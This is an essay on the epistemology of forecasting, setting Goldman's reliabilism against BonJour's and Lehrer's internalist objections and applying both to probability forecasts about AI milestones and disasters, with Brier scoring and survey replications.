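# Being reliable and being knowably reliable about the future of AI

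## Reliability, confirmation and forecasts about AI

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) try to say what AI systems will be able to do, when, and with what effects on the world. A person can forecast well even if nobody has checked, and perhaps even if nobody could. A forecaster is reliable if her way of forecasting tends to give accurate probabilities on a given kind of question. She is knowably reliable if she is reliable and someone can find this out before anyone needs the forecast. Philosophers have argued for decades about what reliability is worth to a person who cannot confirm it, mostly with everyday beliefs in mind, such as those based on sight or memory. The argument matters for AI because governments and companies have to act on forecasts well before the outcomes are known.

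### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

A probability forecast assigns a number to a possible outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Such a forecast is hard to call true or false. If the day stays dry, the forecaster is not obviously wrong, since she gave dry weather a 30% chance. But her forecast can be closer to the truth or further from it, and a scoring rule measures that distance.

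The best-known rule comes from Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In weather forecasting, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, explained, people who knew how their superiors would grade them could shade their forecasts to suit the grade. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do so. For a yes-or-no question the Brier score is

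(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives rain 90%, another gives it 20%, and it rains. The first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Had it stayed dry, they would have scored 0.81 and 0.04. A forecaster's record is her average over many questions. (Brier's own formula also counts the "no rain" side, which doubles every figure, so his scale runs from 0 to 2 where the version above runs from 0 to 1. Some philosophers turn the scale upside down so that higher is better.)

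Why does shading not pay? Say a forecaster really thinks the chance of rain is p but announces f. By her own lights she should expect a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

She cannot change the first term on the right. The second is smallest when f equals p, so her best policy is to announce the probability she believes. Rules with this property are called "strictly proper", and Beddor (2026) builds his account of reliable degrees of belief on them in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*.

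A low score requires some knowledge of the particular case as well as of the averages. Brier printed ten actual rain forecasts, whose scores average about 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, meaning that events she calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, but she would have scored 0.21. Calibration is still worth checking because forecasters often lack it. In a longer series that Brier examined, rain fell on only half of the occasions to which the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more.

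Scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A person who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin will score 0.25 on each toss, and nobody could expect to do better without some way to predict the tosses. So two people's averages are comparable only if they answered the same questions, or equally hard ones. For reasons like this, philosophers disagree about what reliability should mean for probabilities. Dunn (2014), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, argued that being reliable and being close to the truth differ once beliefs come in degrees. He proposed calibration as the measure of reliability, while Beddor prefers accuracy.

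### Why a good record is only evidence

On either measure, reliability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and a forecaster can be reliable before anyone has scored her forecasts. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) defined the reliability of a way of forming beliefs as its "tendency" to produce true ones. He noted that this could mean either how often it succeeds over the long run in the actual world or how often it would succeed across realistic situations that may never come about. He left the choice open because the two figures are roughly the same for everyday processes such as eyesight. This isn't so for forecasts about one-off events, where there are almost no actual cases to count. Calling a forecaster reliable about such events therefore has to be a claim about how she would do in situations like this one.

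A forecaster's track record, meaning their scored forecasts on questions with known outcomes, is evidence about their reliability. But it can make an unreliable forecaster look good or a reliable one look bad. If a thousand people answer ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about one of them will get all ten right. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent events a 90% chance each has roughly a one-in-four chance that two or more of them won't happen. Both kinds of error become less likely as the record gets longer.

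Copying can make a track record misleading in a subtler way. Eder and Brössel point out in *Experts* that a record should count only what a person achieved independently of others, since nobody acquires Einstein's record by adopting his beliefs. Someone who has repeated the consensus on every AI question so far may have excellent scores but no idea what to say when there is no consensus. On their account, an expert also needs the ability to answer new questions.

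It can also be unclear which questions a forecaster's track record applies to. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any single judgement belongs to many types, some broad and some narrow, and each type has its own success rate. A forecast about an AI disaster is a forecast about technology, about AI and about a rare catastrophe, and the same person might be good at one of these and poor at another. Reliability can also change over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives the example of weather forecasts, which are more reliable now than they were twenty years ago. A method for forecasting AI could become less reliable if the field began to change in a new way.

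### Externalism and internalism

Externalism is the view that whether a belief is justified or known can depend on facts the believer has no access to, such as the reliability of her method. Its most prominent form is reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified, or counts as knowledge, when a reliable process produced it. Goldman arrived at reliabilism by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning give justified beliefs, while guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation give unjustified ones. He explained the difference by noting that people who rely on guesswork or wishful thinking are often wrong. On his view, a person can be justified in holding a belief she cannot defend. For example, she may have formed it years ago on excellent evidence that she has since forgotten. Goldman also rejected the KK principle, which is that anyone who knows something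 also knows that she knows it.

Internalism is the view that justification depends on what is accessible from the believer's own perspective. Some internalists count only what a person could discover by reflection, and others count everything in her mental life (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*). Either way, two people who are alike in the relevant respects are justified in believing the same things. Two forecasters might have the same evidence, memories and feeling of confidence, though only the first has hunches that track the truth. If neither has any sign of which one she is, an internalist has to say that both are justified or that neither is. An externalist can say that only the first is justified.

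One can be an externalist about knowledge and an internalist about justification. On that view, a reliable forecaster might know something that she is not justified in believing. Externalists and internalists agree that a person can be reliable without being aware of it, but they disagree about whether such reliability can help make her beliefs justified or make them knowledge.

### Who could confirm it, and when

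Whether anyone can tell that a forecaster is reliable depends on who is judging. The forecaster might be able to tell from her own past successes, and a fellow specialist might be able to tell by going through her reasoning, but a member of the public might have only her reputation and her scores to go on. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, treated the specialist's problem and the layperson's problem separately, because a specialist can test a colleague against her own knowledge of the subject, which a layperson lacks. He also distinguished being an expert from having a reputation as one. Goldman (2016), in *Expertise*, later explained that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, since an expert who has just arrived in town has no reputation yet and a fraud may have an excellent one.

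Whether an ordinary person can check a statement also depends on the date. Goldman's 2001 example is that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000, an ordinary person could only guess whether that was true, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Astronomers can be recognized as experts before 2130 because people have already seen many of their earlier predictions come true. Other fields offer less of this evidence, and it may not be possible to establish that a person was an expert until decades or centuries after her death.

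For anyone with a decision to make, the relevant date is when they must decide. An expert is unrecognised if nobody has identified them, perhaps because nobody has looked, and unrecognisable if nobody could identify them before the decision, however hard they looked. The table lists the most common cases.

| Case | Who could confirm the reliability before the decision | What the outcome adds |
|---|---|---|
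| Reliable and aware of it, like a weather forecaster with years of good scores | She could, and so could anyone who reads the scores | One more entry in a long record |
| Reliable but self-doubting, like a forecaster who puts her good scores down to luck | Anyone who reads the scores, including her if she trusted them | One more success, which she may again put down to luck |
| Reliable with private evidence, like an employee of an AI company who sees unpublished results | She and colleagues with the same access, but no outsider | Outsiders can at last compare forecast and event |
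| Reliable, with no one able to tell | No one | Some evidence, too late for the decision |
| Unreliable but impressive, like a famous pundit whom nobody has scored | No one, as there is no reliability to confirm, though many people think they see it | A chance to notice the error, if anyone kept the forecast |

Some evidence about the future of AI is private. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI companies hold the most informative data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal measures of productivity. An employee who has seen those data may have excellent grounds for her forecast but not be allowed to share them. They also warn that researchers at these companies have incentives to play up AI's contribution, so an outsider who hears a confident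 forecast from an employee cannot easily tell whether it is based on private data or meant to promote the company's work.

Impressive but unreliable forecasters are not rare. Writing in Project Syndicate, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described sceptics' worry that the mass media pick pundits who cater to popular prejudice, so fame might even go with lower accuracy. If the sceptics are right, people who use fame as a guide will do worse than those who ignore it.

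### The case of AI

The forecasts about AI that matter most have the fewest outcomes to check them against. Brier's colleagues could build up a record in weeks because they were forecasting rain over six-hour periods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND's April 2026 review defines as systems able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, will arrive at most once. It had not arrived when the review was published, so there was no settled case on which to score forecasts of its timing. Many forecasters did have records on shorter and better-defined AI questions, including those in forecasting tournaments, but Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration there need not carry over to long-range questions with vague terms. They also found no empirical basis for deciding whether to give more weight to AI researchers, who know the subject, or to people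 with proven forecasting skill, who mostly do not. Some credible forecasters expected AGI within one to four years, which would leave little time to find out whose judgement should weigh more.

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, have equal records on settled AI questions. Asked for the probability of a large AI disaster by 2040, Ada says 20% and Ben says 1%. Ada is in fact reliable on questions of this kind, but nobody can tell, including Ada. Her record does not show it, because Ben's is just as good and he disagrees with her by a factor of twenty. The settled questions were about nearer and more ordinary things, and whatever makes the two disagree about a disaster made no difference to their records on those questions.

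Ada's reliability does not guarantee that her 20% is the best possible figure this time, but suppose it is. Then there is an 80% chance that 2040 comes without a disaster, in which case Ada would score worse than Ben (0.04 against 0.0001) even though her probability was right.

A 2040 without a disaster would be only weak evidence against Ada's forecast. Ben gave "no disaster" a probability of 99% and Ada gave it 80%, so that outcome would favour his forecast over hers by only about 1.24 to 1. A disaster would favour hers by 20 to 1, but that evidence would come too late to help prevent it.

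## The view that reliability is enough

An externalist can agree that nobody will be able to check Ada's 20% estimate in time and still think she is justified in giving it. On this view, the difficulty of checking limits what people can know about her reliability, but it doesn't make her judgement any worse. Externalists don't object to track records, but they think a reliable person can have justified beliefs, and can be an expert, even if neither she nor anyone else has such evidence of her reliability.

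### Goldman's theory step by step

In his 1979 paper, Goldman wanted to explain what makes a belief justified without using the word "justified" or any close relative, such as "has good grounds". Explaining justified beliefs as beliefs with good grounds would only raise the question of what makes the grounds good. So he used only terms such as belief, truth, cause and frequency.

He then argued that the cause of a belief affects whether it is justified. Suppose Nelson comes to believe a complicated mathematical truth through confused reasoning. A mathematical truth could not have been false, so his belief was bound to be true, but it is still unjustified because of how he arrived at it.

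Goldman thought a belief has a good cause if that cause is reliable, and he gave two rules. Under the first, a belief that results from a process that does not start from other beliefs, such as seeing, is justified if the process is reliable. The second covers reasoning and memory, which work on beliefs the person already has. Good reasoning from false premises often leads to a false conclusion, so Goldman required only that reasoning be "conditionally reliable", meaning that its results are mostly true when its starting points are true. A belief that comes from reasoning is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs are justified.

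Suppose Ada reads reports about AI systems, remembers how earlier technologies developed, and reasons her way to 20%. If her reading and memory are sound and her reasoning is conditionally reliable, her forecast is justified. Neither of Goldman's rules depends on what Ada or anyone else thinks of her method. Goldman was writing about beliefs that are simply true or false, so applying his rules to a probability requires a measure of reliability such as Dunn's or Beddor's.

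Goldman noticed that a chain of fairly reliable steps can be very unreliable as a whole, which matters for forecasts built on long arguments. If each of ten independent steps goes right nine times in ten, all ten go right only about 35% of the time, yet every step may pass his test. He replied that he was describing the ordinary notion of justification, which people formed without such chains in mind, and that one could strengthen the rules. An externalist who wants to credit Ada should probably strengthen them and ask whether her whole method is reliable.

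The theory also needed an exception. In one example, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia at that age and that his "memories" of it are invented. Jones continues to trust his memories anyway. His memory is reliable, but Goldman thought Jones was no longer justified in relying on it. Philosophers call what his parents told him a defeater, a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have.

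One way to deal with the Jones case would be to require everyone to have a reliably formed belief that their method is reliable. Goldman rejected this, partly because animals and young children have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. He proposed instead that a belief is unjustified if another reliable way of thinking available to the person, such as taking proper account of evidence she already has, would have led her to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this wording has problems when one defeater is defeated by another, but many reliabilists want some condition of this kind. Under such a condition, Ada would lose her justification if she had good evidence against her method, but not merely because she lacked evidence for it.

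Goldman made one concession that weakens the case for Ada. He imagined that wishful thinking turns out to be reliable because a kindly demon is about to start making our wishes come true. People would still refuse to call wishful beliefs justified. He concluded that we call beliefs justified when we *believe* that their source is reliable, whether or not it is. By that standard, hardly anyone would call Ada justified, since hardly anyone has a view about her method. To hold the strong position, an externalist has to add that people can be wrong about who is justified, just as they can be wrong about whether a glass is fragile.

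### From justified beliefs to unrecognised experts

Goldman defined experts similarly. In his 2001 paper, he proposed that an expert in a field has more true beliefs about it, and fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because someone could meet this condition just by being slightly less wrong than badly misinformed neighbours, he added that an expert must have a substantial number of true beliefs. She also needs the skill to find true answers to new questions. In 2016, Goldman instead started from an expert's ability to help others solve problems they could not solve alone, but he still explained this ability mainly by the expert's true beliefs.

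Goldman separated expertise from reputation in response to writers such as the philosopher Matt Stichter, who had written that if someone declares himself an expert, "we can always reply, 'Only if we say you are'". On Goldman's definition, a person could be an expert while hiding her expertise from her friends and the public.

Under Goldman's truth-based conditions, there can be experts whom nobody recognises. The conditions concern what a person believes and can work out, not what evidence other people could obtain. Someone can therefore meet them before anyone has noticed, and even when nobody could find out before a decision. Goldman replied "such is life" to the complaint that an expert might then go unidentified for centuries, since facts can be hard to discover and still be facts.

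Goldman's critics have changed his definition of an expert without closing this gap. Croce, in *On What It Takes to Be an Expert*, points out that experts may have more false beliefs than laypeople, because they have opinions on many questions that laypeople never consider. He defines experts by their capacity to contribute to progress in their field. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, adds that reliability alone does not make an expert, since a sceptic who suspends judgement on nearly everything will seldom be wrong. Similarly, someone who makes two safe forecasts a year is not an expert on AI, however reliable she is. But a person could meet Croce's definition, or answer many hard questions well, without anybody knowing it, and Grundmann counts unrecognised scientific geniuses as experts.

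Goldman's 2016 wording fits less easily with an expert like Ada, whom nobody *could* recognise, because it is unclear how she could help laypeople who cannot tell her from a crank. Goldman might reply that she has a capacity she has had no chance to use, like his expert who has just arrived in town. Unlike Ada, though, the newcomer can earn a reputation in time to be useful. Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be someone inquirers can pick out comes from a similar concern.

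### Whether people must vouch for their own methods

The simplest argument for externalism comes from animals and children. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, writes that his dog knows a walk is coming because it sees him getting out the chain. The dog has no idea what makes one fact good evidence for another. An adult may also learn the local news from a newspaper that she has correctly assumed, without checking, to be reliable.

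This counts against the claim that all knowledge requires assessing one's method. But an opponent can still make a narrower claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka could say that we use an everyday concept of knowledge for animals and children, while many philosophers have been interested in a stronger one. Unlike a dog, Ada can ask herself why she trusts her forecasts, and perhaps anyone who can ask that question needs some answer to it.

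Alston thought that those who demand an answer often confuse two questions: whether someone is justified in believing, say, that a car is parked outside, and whether they are justified in believing that they are so justified. Keith Lehrer had argued that a man who sees something red needs independent information that conditions are normal and that he is normal himself. Alston replied that the man needs this information to establish that his belief is justified, but that for the belief to *be* justified, it may be enough that conditions are in fact normal. He compared this with food, which nourishes a man whether or not he knows that it isn't cardboard.

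Alston also distinguished being justified in a belief from the activity of justifying it, which people usually do when someone challenges them. If Ada cannot defend her 20% in a debate, she has failed at the activity, but her belief may still have been justified.

Alston was right that these are separate questions, but separating them does not answer either one. He acknowledged this, writing that the existence of unreflective knowledge "needs careful consideration". An internalist can accept the distinction and still hold that a forecaster needs some reason to trust her method. *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* also objects that rationalists who adopt the distinction end up holding their views on faith. That seems fair against anyone who uses the distinction to avoid giving reasons when asked, but it is less convincing against the more modest claim that a person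 may have been justified all along.

A stronger argument is that requiring credentials leads to a regress. Suppose that Ada may rely on a method only after she has certified it. To certify her forecasting, she must look up old forecasts, remember what happened and do some arithmetic, so she must first certify her eyesight, memory and arithmetic. She will need other methods for that. Either this goes on forever, or she argues in a circle, or she eventually relies on something uncertified. Alston discusses a similar argument from the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus. Alston answers that a belief only needs to meet a correct standard and the believer need not know that there is one, so "the regress never gets started."

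The regress is a good reason to let people trust some methods without certifying them, but there might be only a few such methods. Ada could trust eyesight, memory and arithmetic without certifying them and still need some check on anything as unusual as a method for forecasting AI disasters. Requiring that check doesn't start a regress.

If people may rely on unchecked methods, they can also use a method's own results to "confirm" that it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this problem with an example from Jonathan Vogel. Roxanne believes whatever her fuel gauge reads, though she has no reason to think it accurate. Each time she looks, she notes that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, and concludes that the gauge was right. After many looks she infers that it is reliable, although she has never checked the tank in any other way. If the gauge does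 work, a simple reliabilist has trouble saying which step was wrong. Ada could "confirm" her own reliability just as easily, by comparing her forecasts with her own expectations. Any other theory that lets people trust something without first checking it faces the same problem, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

### People who are right and cannot say why

Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, offers cases in which ordinary intuition seems to favour the externalist, though many philosophers have thought it favours the internalist. In one, Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at a friend's house. The friend's father is friendly all evening, but she leaves convinced, without being able to say why, that he is racist against Arabs. He is racist, and Nour has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues, as she reliably does with the people she meets. Srinivasan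 thinks that Nour's belief is justified, and that Nour would lose knowledge if she gave it up.

In another of Srinivasan's cases, Charles, a working-class man who has just joined an Oxford college, correctly judges that some colleagues have treated him in a classist way. The Master of the college, whose judgement he has trusted, assures him that he is being oversensitive. Charles has no good answer but does not change his mind, and Srinivasan thinks he is still justified. In a contrasting case, Radha's husband beats her, and she believes she deserves it because everyone she knows agrees and her own reflection supports it. Srinivasan thinks Radha's belief is excusable but not justified, because a patriarchal illusion has cut her off from the truth.

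Nour's case has the same structure as BonJour's clairvoyant, a standard counterexample to reliabilism, so anyone who sides with Nour and against the clairvoyant has to explain the difference. Some of readers' sympathy for Nour may come from knowing from the start that she is right. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, discussing these cases, says he can hear a sense of "justified" in which every true belief is justified. Johnson King (2022), in *Radical internalism*, shares Srinivasan's view that ideology distorts people's evidence and thinking but denies that this favours externalism. Pettigrew (2021) also argues against Srinivasan.

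Externalists disagree about Charles. Like Jones, he ignores a trusted person who tells him, wrongly, that his source is unreliable. Goldman thought that Jones lost his justification, while Srinivasan thinks that Charles keeps his. If Ada's respected colleagues told her that she was prone to alarm, the two philosophers might disagree about whether her 20% estimate was still justified.

Nour's sensitivity is also easier to believe in than Ada's. A person can meet many people, some racist and some not, and learn to tell them apart without realizing it, but nobody has lived through many large AI disasters. The case of Nour suggests what we should think of Ada *if* she has a comparable sensitivity, but it gives us no reason to think that she or anyone else has one.

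Three older examples separate reliability from things that usually accompany it. The first is about a chicken-sexer, who separates male and female chicks for a hatchery soon after they hatch, when they look almost alike. In the philosophers' version of the story, she is experienced and gets nearly all of them right, but she can't explain how and may even be mistaken about which of her senses she is using. Externalists usually say that she knows which chicks are male.

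A person can feel that she is guessing and still know the answer, as in the case of the unconfident examinee. Philosophers disagree about whether she also believes it. *Knowing Without Believing* (2011) describes Colin Radford's 1966 example of Jean, a student who feels sure that he knows no English history. Asked for dates such as the death of Queen Elizabeth I, he thinks he is guessing, but many of his answers are correct. Radford took this to be knowledge without belief. *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief* (Rose and Schaffer, 2012) discusses a similar student who panics in an examination and writes "1603" as a guess. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel had surveyed people about this and four similar cases, and found that most respondents credited the person with knowledge while only a minority credited her with belief. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to ask about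 belief as information stored in the mind, the results reversed. In their view, the student believes the date all along and panic keeps her from recalling it, much as packing keeps a fragile glass from breaking.

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey imagines a modest doctor who doubts herself too much to believe her own diagnoses, although what she tells her patients is reliably true. Lackey suggests that reliable testimony might be enough for expertise, whatever the expert believes. This goes further than Goldman's definition, which counts true beliefs. On this view, a forecaster could be an expert on AI even if she published the output of a good method and privately thought it absurd.

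These examples make it plausible that a person can be reliable, and perhaps know things, without being able to tell. But in all three, somebody else could find out. The hatchery can wait for the chicks to grow up, the examiner has a list of dates, and later tests can confirm or refute a diagnosis. So the examples do not show that someone can be an expert when *nobody* can tell. That claim rests on Goldman's definition of an expert, which anyone who thinks expertise has to be detectable will reject.

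### What the view grants Ada

On Goldman's 2001 account, Ada is an expert on AI disasters today if her probabilities about them are much more accurate than most people's and she can answer a good range of new questions about them. Her 20% forecast is justified if it came from a reliable method applied to justified beliefs and she has no defeater. Because of the generality problem, whether she is an expert and whether her forecast is justified both depend on how we describe her method and her domain. If we describe the method so narrowly that it has produced only this forecast, its success rate depends only on how this forecast turned out.

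It is less clear whether she has knowledge. She cannot know there will be a disaster, because she thinks there probably won't be one. At most she might know that the probability is about 20%, if there is a fact about the probability and she did not reach her estimate by luck.

It is also unclear what Ada may say. Goldman notes that some philosophers think people should assert only what they know, while others think they may assert whatever it is reasonable for them to believe. If Ada does know the probability, even the stricter rule allows her to state it. But if she says "my forecasts about this are reliable", she is making a further claim, and she has nothing to support it.

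Ada's reliability also gives other people no reason to follow her. Alston required little of the believer herself, but he held that I am justified in accepting your claim only if I am justified in supposing that *you* are justified. A minister who hears 20% from Ada and 1% from Ben has no reason to suppose that one is justified rather than the other. Lackey reaches a similar conclusion about fields in which experts disagree widely. If we cannot tell who the experts are, she argues, we are no better able to benefit from them than if there were none.

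## The view that a forecaster needs reasons to trust herself

If a minister has no reason to prefer Ada's 20% to Ben's 1%, Ada seems to have no reason either. She can't tell that she is reliable any more than the minister can. Many internalists conclude that she isn't justified in believing her own forecast, even if her method is in fact reliable, because she has no sign that it is.

### Norman and Mr Truetemp

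The philosopher Laurence BonJour made this objection famous with a series of imaginary clairvoyants, whom Hauptli (2013) reviews in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour’s Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Each has a reliable power and uses it to form a true belief about where the President is. Samantha ignores evidence that he is somewhere else. Casper has tried many times to confirm his power and always failed. Maud's friends have given her a great deal of evidence that nobody is clairvoyant. An externalist can deal with all three cases by also requiring that the believer have no good reason to think that the belief is false or that its source is unreliable.

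Norman is a harder case. He has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own possession of it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York City, and he is right. The extra conditions don't rule out his belief, because he has no evidence to ignore. BonJour thinks the belief is still unjustified, because believers have a duty to reflect critically on what they believe, and if Norman did so, he would find that he knows of no way he could have learned where the President is. An observer who knew about Norman's power could use him like a thermometer, but Norman can't do the same because he doesn't know he has it.

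Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and he has to bet on either this belief or the one from his clairvoyance. BonJour thinks the rational choice is to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, however reliable the clairvoyance is.

Keith Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp raises a similar problem about knowledge. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and makes him think of the correct figure. Truetemp is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so much, but he never checks a thermometer. One day he thinks that it is 104 degrees, and it is. Lehrer denies that he knows this. Mattey (2002) explains in *Externalism and the Truth Connection* that, for Lehrer, knowledge requires knowing that one's information is correct, and Truetemp has never assessed the source of his information.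 Lehrer (1990) makes the same point in *Theory of Knowledge* about someone who reads a working clock with no idea whether it works. She gets the right time from a reliable source, but in his view she doesn't *know* the time. Lehrer's test is how well a person can answer the question "How do you know?"

### The principle, and what it means for Ada

BonJour's principle is roughly that if a belief's truth is an accident from the believer's own perspective, she is irresponsible to hold it and the belief is unjustified.

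Unlike Norman, who can give no reasons for his belief, Ada has read a lot about AI and can list her reasons for worrying. But Ben may have read the same things, and she has no reason to think that her way of turning this reading into a number gives accurate numbers. So the objection applies to her 20% and not to her belief that a disaster is possible. For all she can tell, it would be an accident if 20% were closer to the right figure than 1% or 50%.

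The example of the bet also applies to Ada. Suppose she also gives a 20% chance that some AI system will pass a certain test by spring, a kind of question on which she has scored well for years. If she would accept the same odds on both events, she treats the two forecasts as equally well founded, and BonJour would say that they aren't. If she prefers to bet on the test, she has doubts about the disaster forecast that the 20% figure doesn't reflect.

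Some philosophers reject the talk of duty. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour relies on a "highly questionable" idea of rationality and responsibility. One problem is that people can't choose most of their beliefs. BonJour answers that they can still decline to reason from them or act on them. That answer works better for forecasters than for most people, because even if Ada can't help feeling that 20% is right, she doesn't have to publish it.

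Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, has a better counterexample. You can tell without looking whether your legs are slightly apart. Most people have no idea how they do this, and many believe in a list of five senses that leaves it out, yet they aren't irresponsible. This counts against a duty to investigate the source of every belief. It helps Norman less, because people have been checking their sense of where their limbs are since infancy, every time they looked down.

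### Whether other people share the Truetemp verdict

Lehrer's example counts against externalism only if Truetemp lacks knowledge, and philosophers have mostly relied on their own reactions to decide whether he does. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008) surveyed 228 undergraduates about a version in which a falling rock rewires the brain of a man called Charles, so that he is always right about the temperature. The students rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that Charles knows it is 71 degrees in his room. Agreement was lower among students who had just read about a chemist who clearly knows that a mixture is poisonous, and higher among those who had just read about a man who guesses a coin toss from a "special feeling". The researchers concluded that reactions this unstable are poor evidence against reliabilism. Wright (2010) found a similar pattern using yes-or-no answers.

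The pattern has mostly failed to replicate. Ziółkowski ran three replications with larger samples and found no effect of order (*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions*, 2019). Another team then ran three bigger experiments online, with 1,626, 740 and 555 participants. The table gives the average rating, or the share of people who said that Charles knows.

| Experiment | Charles's case alone | After a clear case of knowledge | After a clear case of ignorance |
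|---|---|---|---|
| Swain, Alexander and Weinberg, 1 to 5 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Replication, 1,626 people, 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Wright's first experiment, yes or no | – | 40% | 55% |
| Replication, 740 people, yes or no | 39% | 41% | 57% |
| Wright's second experiment, yes or no | – | 57% | 84% |
| Replication, 555 people, yes or no, close to Lehrer's wording | 61% | 65% | 68% |

Only the experiment with 740 people found an order effect of any size, and the team suspected that it was a false positive. In that experiment, people who first read about a woman looking at a real barn among fake ones were more likely to say that Charles knows, whereas Wright had found the opposite.

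The first column matters more here. With nearly Lehrer's wording, 61% of people said that Charles knows the temperature, so Lehrer can't claim that common sense is on his side. But the answer format may also matter. The falling-rock story averaged above the midpoint of the scale, yet only 39% of another group said yes to it. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) recalls that researchers used to treat priming and framing effects as parts of one story about how easily people's judgements shift. The Truetemp results seem to fit his title's claim about framing, if the choice between a scale and a yes-or-no answer counts as framing.

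None of this shows what Charles himself should think. The participants knew from the story that he is always right, which put them in the position of BonJour's observer with the thermometer, but Charles didn't know this. An internalist can accept that most people would call his belief knowledge and still ask whether he could sensibly bet on it.

### Adding a condition about defeaters

Goldman's condition requires that no reliable way of thinking available to the person would have led her to drop the belief. It correctly counts Samantha, Casper and Maud as unjustified, because each would have dropped the belief by taking proper account of the evidence. Norman had no such evidence, so on BonJour's reading Goldman's condition leaves him justified. Some externalists reply that Norman should have been suspicious because people in general don't seem to have powers like his. BonJour stipulated that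 Norman has no evidence of that kind, but it is hard to imagine an adult who has none, so readers who judge him unjustified may be relying on evidence that they have and he lacks.

BonJour also has a counterexample to Goldman's condition. Cecil, a historian, answers a question correctly by ordinary research. He has a crystal ball that is generally right about such things, but this time it would have been wrong. If he had consulted it, he would have given up his true belief. Goldman's condition seems to make Cecil unjustified for not consulting an object that he has no reason to trust. This looks like a problem with the wording. If the condition covers only evidence that a person already has, Cecil is justified, while Casper and Maud are still unjustified.

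A no-defeater clause of this kind is now common among externalists, but it can look arbitrary, because it lets reasons take away Ada's justification even though she needs no reasons to have it. An externalist can answer that ignoring contrary evidence is itself an unreliable habit. Someone who keeps a belief despite good evidence against its source is relying on that habit as well as on the source.

 

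This answer is convincing in a case like Maud's, where the evidence against the source is strong. It is less convincing on the version of the clause preferred by Michael Bergmann, an externalist, who holds that a person loses her justification if she merely *believes* that she has a defeater. In a review that shares the title of Bergmann's book, *Justification Without Awareness*, Fumerton asks why an unjustified belief should be able to destroy justification when it can't provide any. On Bergmann's version, Ada would lose her justification if she irrationally believed she was a fraud, but could keep it if she vainly dismissed good evidence against her method. It seems better to base the clause on the evidence she has.

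Other reliabilists try to explain away the judgment that Norman is unjustified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman later proposed that people keep mental lists of good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's bad list, so they call Norman unjustified even when they know that he is reliable in the story. If Goldman is right, people's verdict on Ada will depend on whether they group her with weather forecasters or with pundits.

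Jack Lyons instead adds the requirement that a belief that doesn't come from reasoning is justified only if it comes from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power sounds more like the result of an accident, and Truetemp's came from surgery. The requirement would explain why someone might think that Nour, who has learned to read people, has justified beliefs and Norman doesn't. It applies less to Ada, because her forecast comes largely from reasoning.

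### Bergmann's dilemma

Bergmann's main argument is that internalists can't meet their own requirement for justification. In *A Dilemma for Internalism*, he takes internalism to be the view that a belief is justified only if the person who holds it is aware, or could become aware, of something that contributes to its justification. He then asks what this awareness involves.

Suppose Ada's good record on near-term AI questions contributes to her justification. On the strong reading, she must be aware of the record and also think of it as a reason to trust her 20% forecast. A baseless thought wouldn't help, so she must be justified in thinking this. She then has to be aware of something that justifies *that* thought, and be justified in thinking that it does. McAllister explains in *How Seemings Resolve Bergmann's Dilemma for Internalism* that this requires an endless series of ever more complicated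 beliefs, which nobody could form.

On the weak reading, Ada only has to be aware of the record; she needn't see that it is relevant to her forecast. This stops the regress, but she would be no better off than Norman, because from her own perspective the accuracy of her 20% forecast is as accidental as before.

*Turtle epistemology*, a 2014 reply to Bergmann, defends the strong reading, but many internalists look for a middle position. Fumerton thinks a person can be directly acquainted with a fact, with her thought, and with the match between them, so she needs no further belief about why she is justified. McAllister appeals to "seemings", experiences in which something feels true. If it seems to you that there is a cup on the table, and you have no reason to doubt it, the truth of your belief is no longer an accident from your perspective.

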